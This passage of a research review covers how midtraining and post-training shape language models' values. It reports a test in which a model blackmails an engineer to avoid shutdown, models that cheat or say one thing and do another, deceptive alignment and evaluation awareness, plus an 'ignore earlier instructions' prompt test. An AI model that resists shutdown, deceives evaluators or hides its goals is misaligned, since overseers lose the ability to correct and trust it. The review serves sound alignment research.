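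In the chat tests, models trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model. This would help explain why the misbehaving model in the earlier experiment improved so much in post-training.

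The result counts against the idea that any early training in good behaviour will carry over to a more capable agent. But OpenAI tried only one kind of document, and only in midtraining, so the result doesn't rule out a stronger effect from pretraining.

Two months later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported a more lasting effect in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained models on documents about the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, and on stories about AI characters who behave admirably. In one of their tests, a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents and stories weren't about blackmail.

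The team then put four versions of a small Claude model through the same reinforcement learning. The three that had learned from the constitution documents kept their advantage over the one that had not, and their behaviour continued to improve.

One possible reason the two companies' results differ is that Anthropic's documents explained principles and the reasons for them, while OpenAI's mostly described what an AI did in particular situations. Another possible reason is the later training. Anthropic's reinforcement learning tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, so they encouraged the same behaviour as the documents, while OpenAI's tasks rewarded correct answers and working code. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training encouraged cheating.

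A model's values may be tied to a character, whereas a person's values apply whatever name others use. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude. Some trained models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. A disposition can therefore remain in a model but have no effect because the situation leads the model to act as a different character.

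### A few contrary examples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) designed later training to work against what a model had learned earlier. In their invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages and can either follow a charter that shares out work fairly or hire the cheapest crew. During midtraining, they trained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about AI systems that follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.

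When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the assistant chose the cheapest crew against the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. A model trained to prefer low prices changed less sharply when 2% of its examples favoured the charter, making the cheapest choice 46% of the time, down from 92%.

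The early lesson was stronger than the 2% figure suggests. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well, so the 164 contrary ones were the only evidence in fine-tuning about which motive should take priority. Even so, they outweighed a much larger amount of earlier text. In real post-training, a few badly chosen rewards could have a similar effect.

The model answered questions about the charter about as accurately as before, and its answers still favoured following rules over making a profit. People's values and behaviour can differ too, but the gap between the model's answers and its choices was extreme. A questionnaire given before and after the contrary examples would have shown a highly stable value, even though the model's choices had reversed.

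Reinforcement learning also weakened the early motive, even without contrary examples. In another model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues ran most of these experiments only once and in a single invented setting, and they expect leading companies to have better methods than the public ones used in this work.

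Later training may weaken an early disposition less when the two are unrelated. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started with a model that had learned compassion for animals in midtraining and scored 60.2% on a test of moral reasoning about animals. After fine-tuning on general helpfulness, it scored 35.7%. After fine-tuning on coding instead, it scored 65.2%, which was not significantly different from its original score. They suggest that helpfulness training interferes more because it overlaps with the compassion training inside the model. The main comparison used only 30 questions, but they found the same pattern in other languages and with reinforcement learning.

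### Which part of post-training sets a model's values?

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, traced how quickly a model's expressed values settle during post-training. At many points in training, they asked models with 3 to 8 billion weights 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. Another model, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. They then averaged these probabilities across all the questions on a topic, with five answers to each question.

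They used two measures of change. For each stance, with *t* and *t′* as the start and end of a training stage,

drift magnitude = probability at *t′* − probability at *t*

drift time = steps needed to come close to the highest or lowest probability / total steps

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of that peak or low point. Drift magnitude is much like mean-level change but describes one model. Drift time has no common counterpart in personality research because measurements there are usually too far apart to show it.

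Supervised fine-tuning changed the models most. When a small Llama model was trained on real conversations between users and a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by .38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on a different data set hardly increased neutral answers but raised the probability of supportive ones by .15. These data sets were meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so a model can pick up a political stance that nobody chose.

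Preference optimisation with two popular data sets usually changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal, although one method raised the probability of supportive answers on climate change by .27. The better and worse answers in these data sets mostly differ in style and express similar values. When the researchers made pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raised support for immigration by .53. Another method, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, had almost no effect.

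The values set in supervised fine-tuning therefore lasted partly because later training gave the models little reason to change them.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, examined whether the order of training matters. They used survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answered differently, and varied the share of training examples that took each side. They compared supervised fine-tuning alone with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, by GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), or by both in either order.

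All five paths exaggerated the imbalance in the examples on the questions those examples covered. If 70% of the examples took the Democratic side, for instance, the model would side with Democrats on more than 70% of the questions where it matched either group. The exaggeration was weakest when DPO came before GRPO and much stronger when the order was reversed. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident in its answers that it rarely tries alternatives, which leaves GRPO with little to reward or discourage.

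The paths also differed in how easily later training could remove a preference. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced examples removed the preference, however strong it was. DPO on balanced examples left it nearly unchanged, and the path with DPO followed by GRPO preserved the most of it. Supervised fine-tuning thus has a strong effect whenever it happens, so its influence in Bhatia and colleagues' study probably doesn't come from happening first.

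The first stage of training can still have an effect that an ordinary test doesn't detect. Liu and colleagues tried to change the answers of models that leaned towards Democrats after three stages. The table shows the share of these models' Democratic answers that switched to the Republican one.

| Leaning after the first stage | After a prompt to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican answer | After further training on Republican answers |
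|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 11% | 28% |
| Neutral | 54% | 41% |
| Republican | 6% | 83% |

All these models leaned the same way at the end, but those that first leaned Republican were by far the easiest to train back. This looks like the rebound that Ji and colleagues described, but within post-training instead of between pretraining and post-training. However, the corresponding figures in the last column were only 26% and 37% after two stages instead of three, and all of these figures come from a single model on party politics. The prompts produced a different pattern, in which the initially neutral models changed most.

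### The untested step

Most of these scores come from answers to questions or choices in invented situations. For the dilemmas, Minder and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave each option instead of letting it answer freely, because such small models often hedge or refuse. The agent tasks at OpenAI and the blackmail tests at Anthropic are closer to real behaviour, but they are still tests.

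The argument from human upbringing also depends on what happens as a model's abilities grow. The two abilities that matter most are long-term planning and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is in training or in real use. A model with both could hide unwanted goals during training, as in deceptive alignment. None of these experiments tracks one model's values from before it has these abilities until after. OpenAI's experiment comes closest, since its models learned to reason after the early lesson, but OpenAI didn't track either ability.

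*It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026) studies what happens when reinforcement learning rewards misbehaviour in models already trained to have a good character. This puts the character under pressure, but the study starts from gpt-oss-20b, a model that can already reason. The character training had mixed effects even before the opposing rewards. The trained models gave harmful answers to at most 1.4% of dangerous requests rewritten as maths problems, compared with 8.1% for the original model. On another test, the share of subtly misaligned answers rose from 1.0% to between 15.0% and 40.5%, depending on the kind of rules the model had learned.

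*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) examines the ability to recognise a test, one part of situational awareness, across several models and stages of training. It cites evidence that larger models are better at this. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

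Researchers could save copies of one model at many points in training and measure each copy's values, its ability to recognize tests and its ability to plan. This would show whether the model's values shift when those abilities appear. Bhatia and colleagues already measure models at many points, but only small models and only during post-training.

The hardest part would be measuring the same thing throughout. A young model may choose honesty in a test because it is disposed to, while a more capable one may do so because it has recognised the test. Psychologists have a similar difficulty with shyness, which looks different in a toddler and an adult, but people don't learn to hide their shyness from researchers as they grow up. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites one study which found that changing a model's internal activity can make it behave more as it would in real use. Researchers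 would need to show that this works equally well at every stage before treating a steady score as evidence of a steady value.
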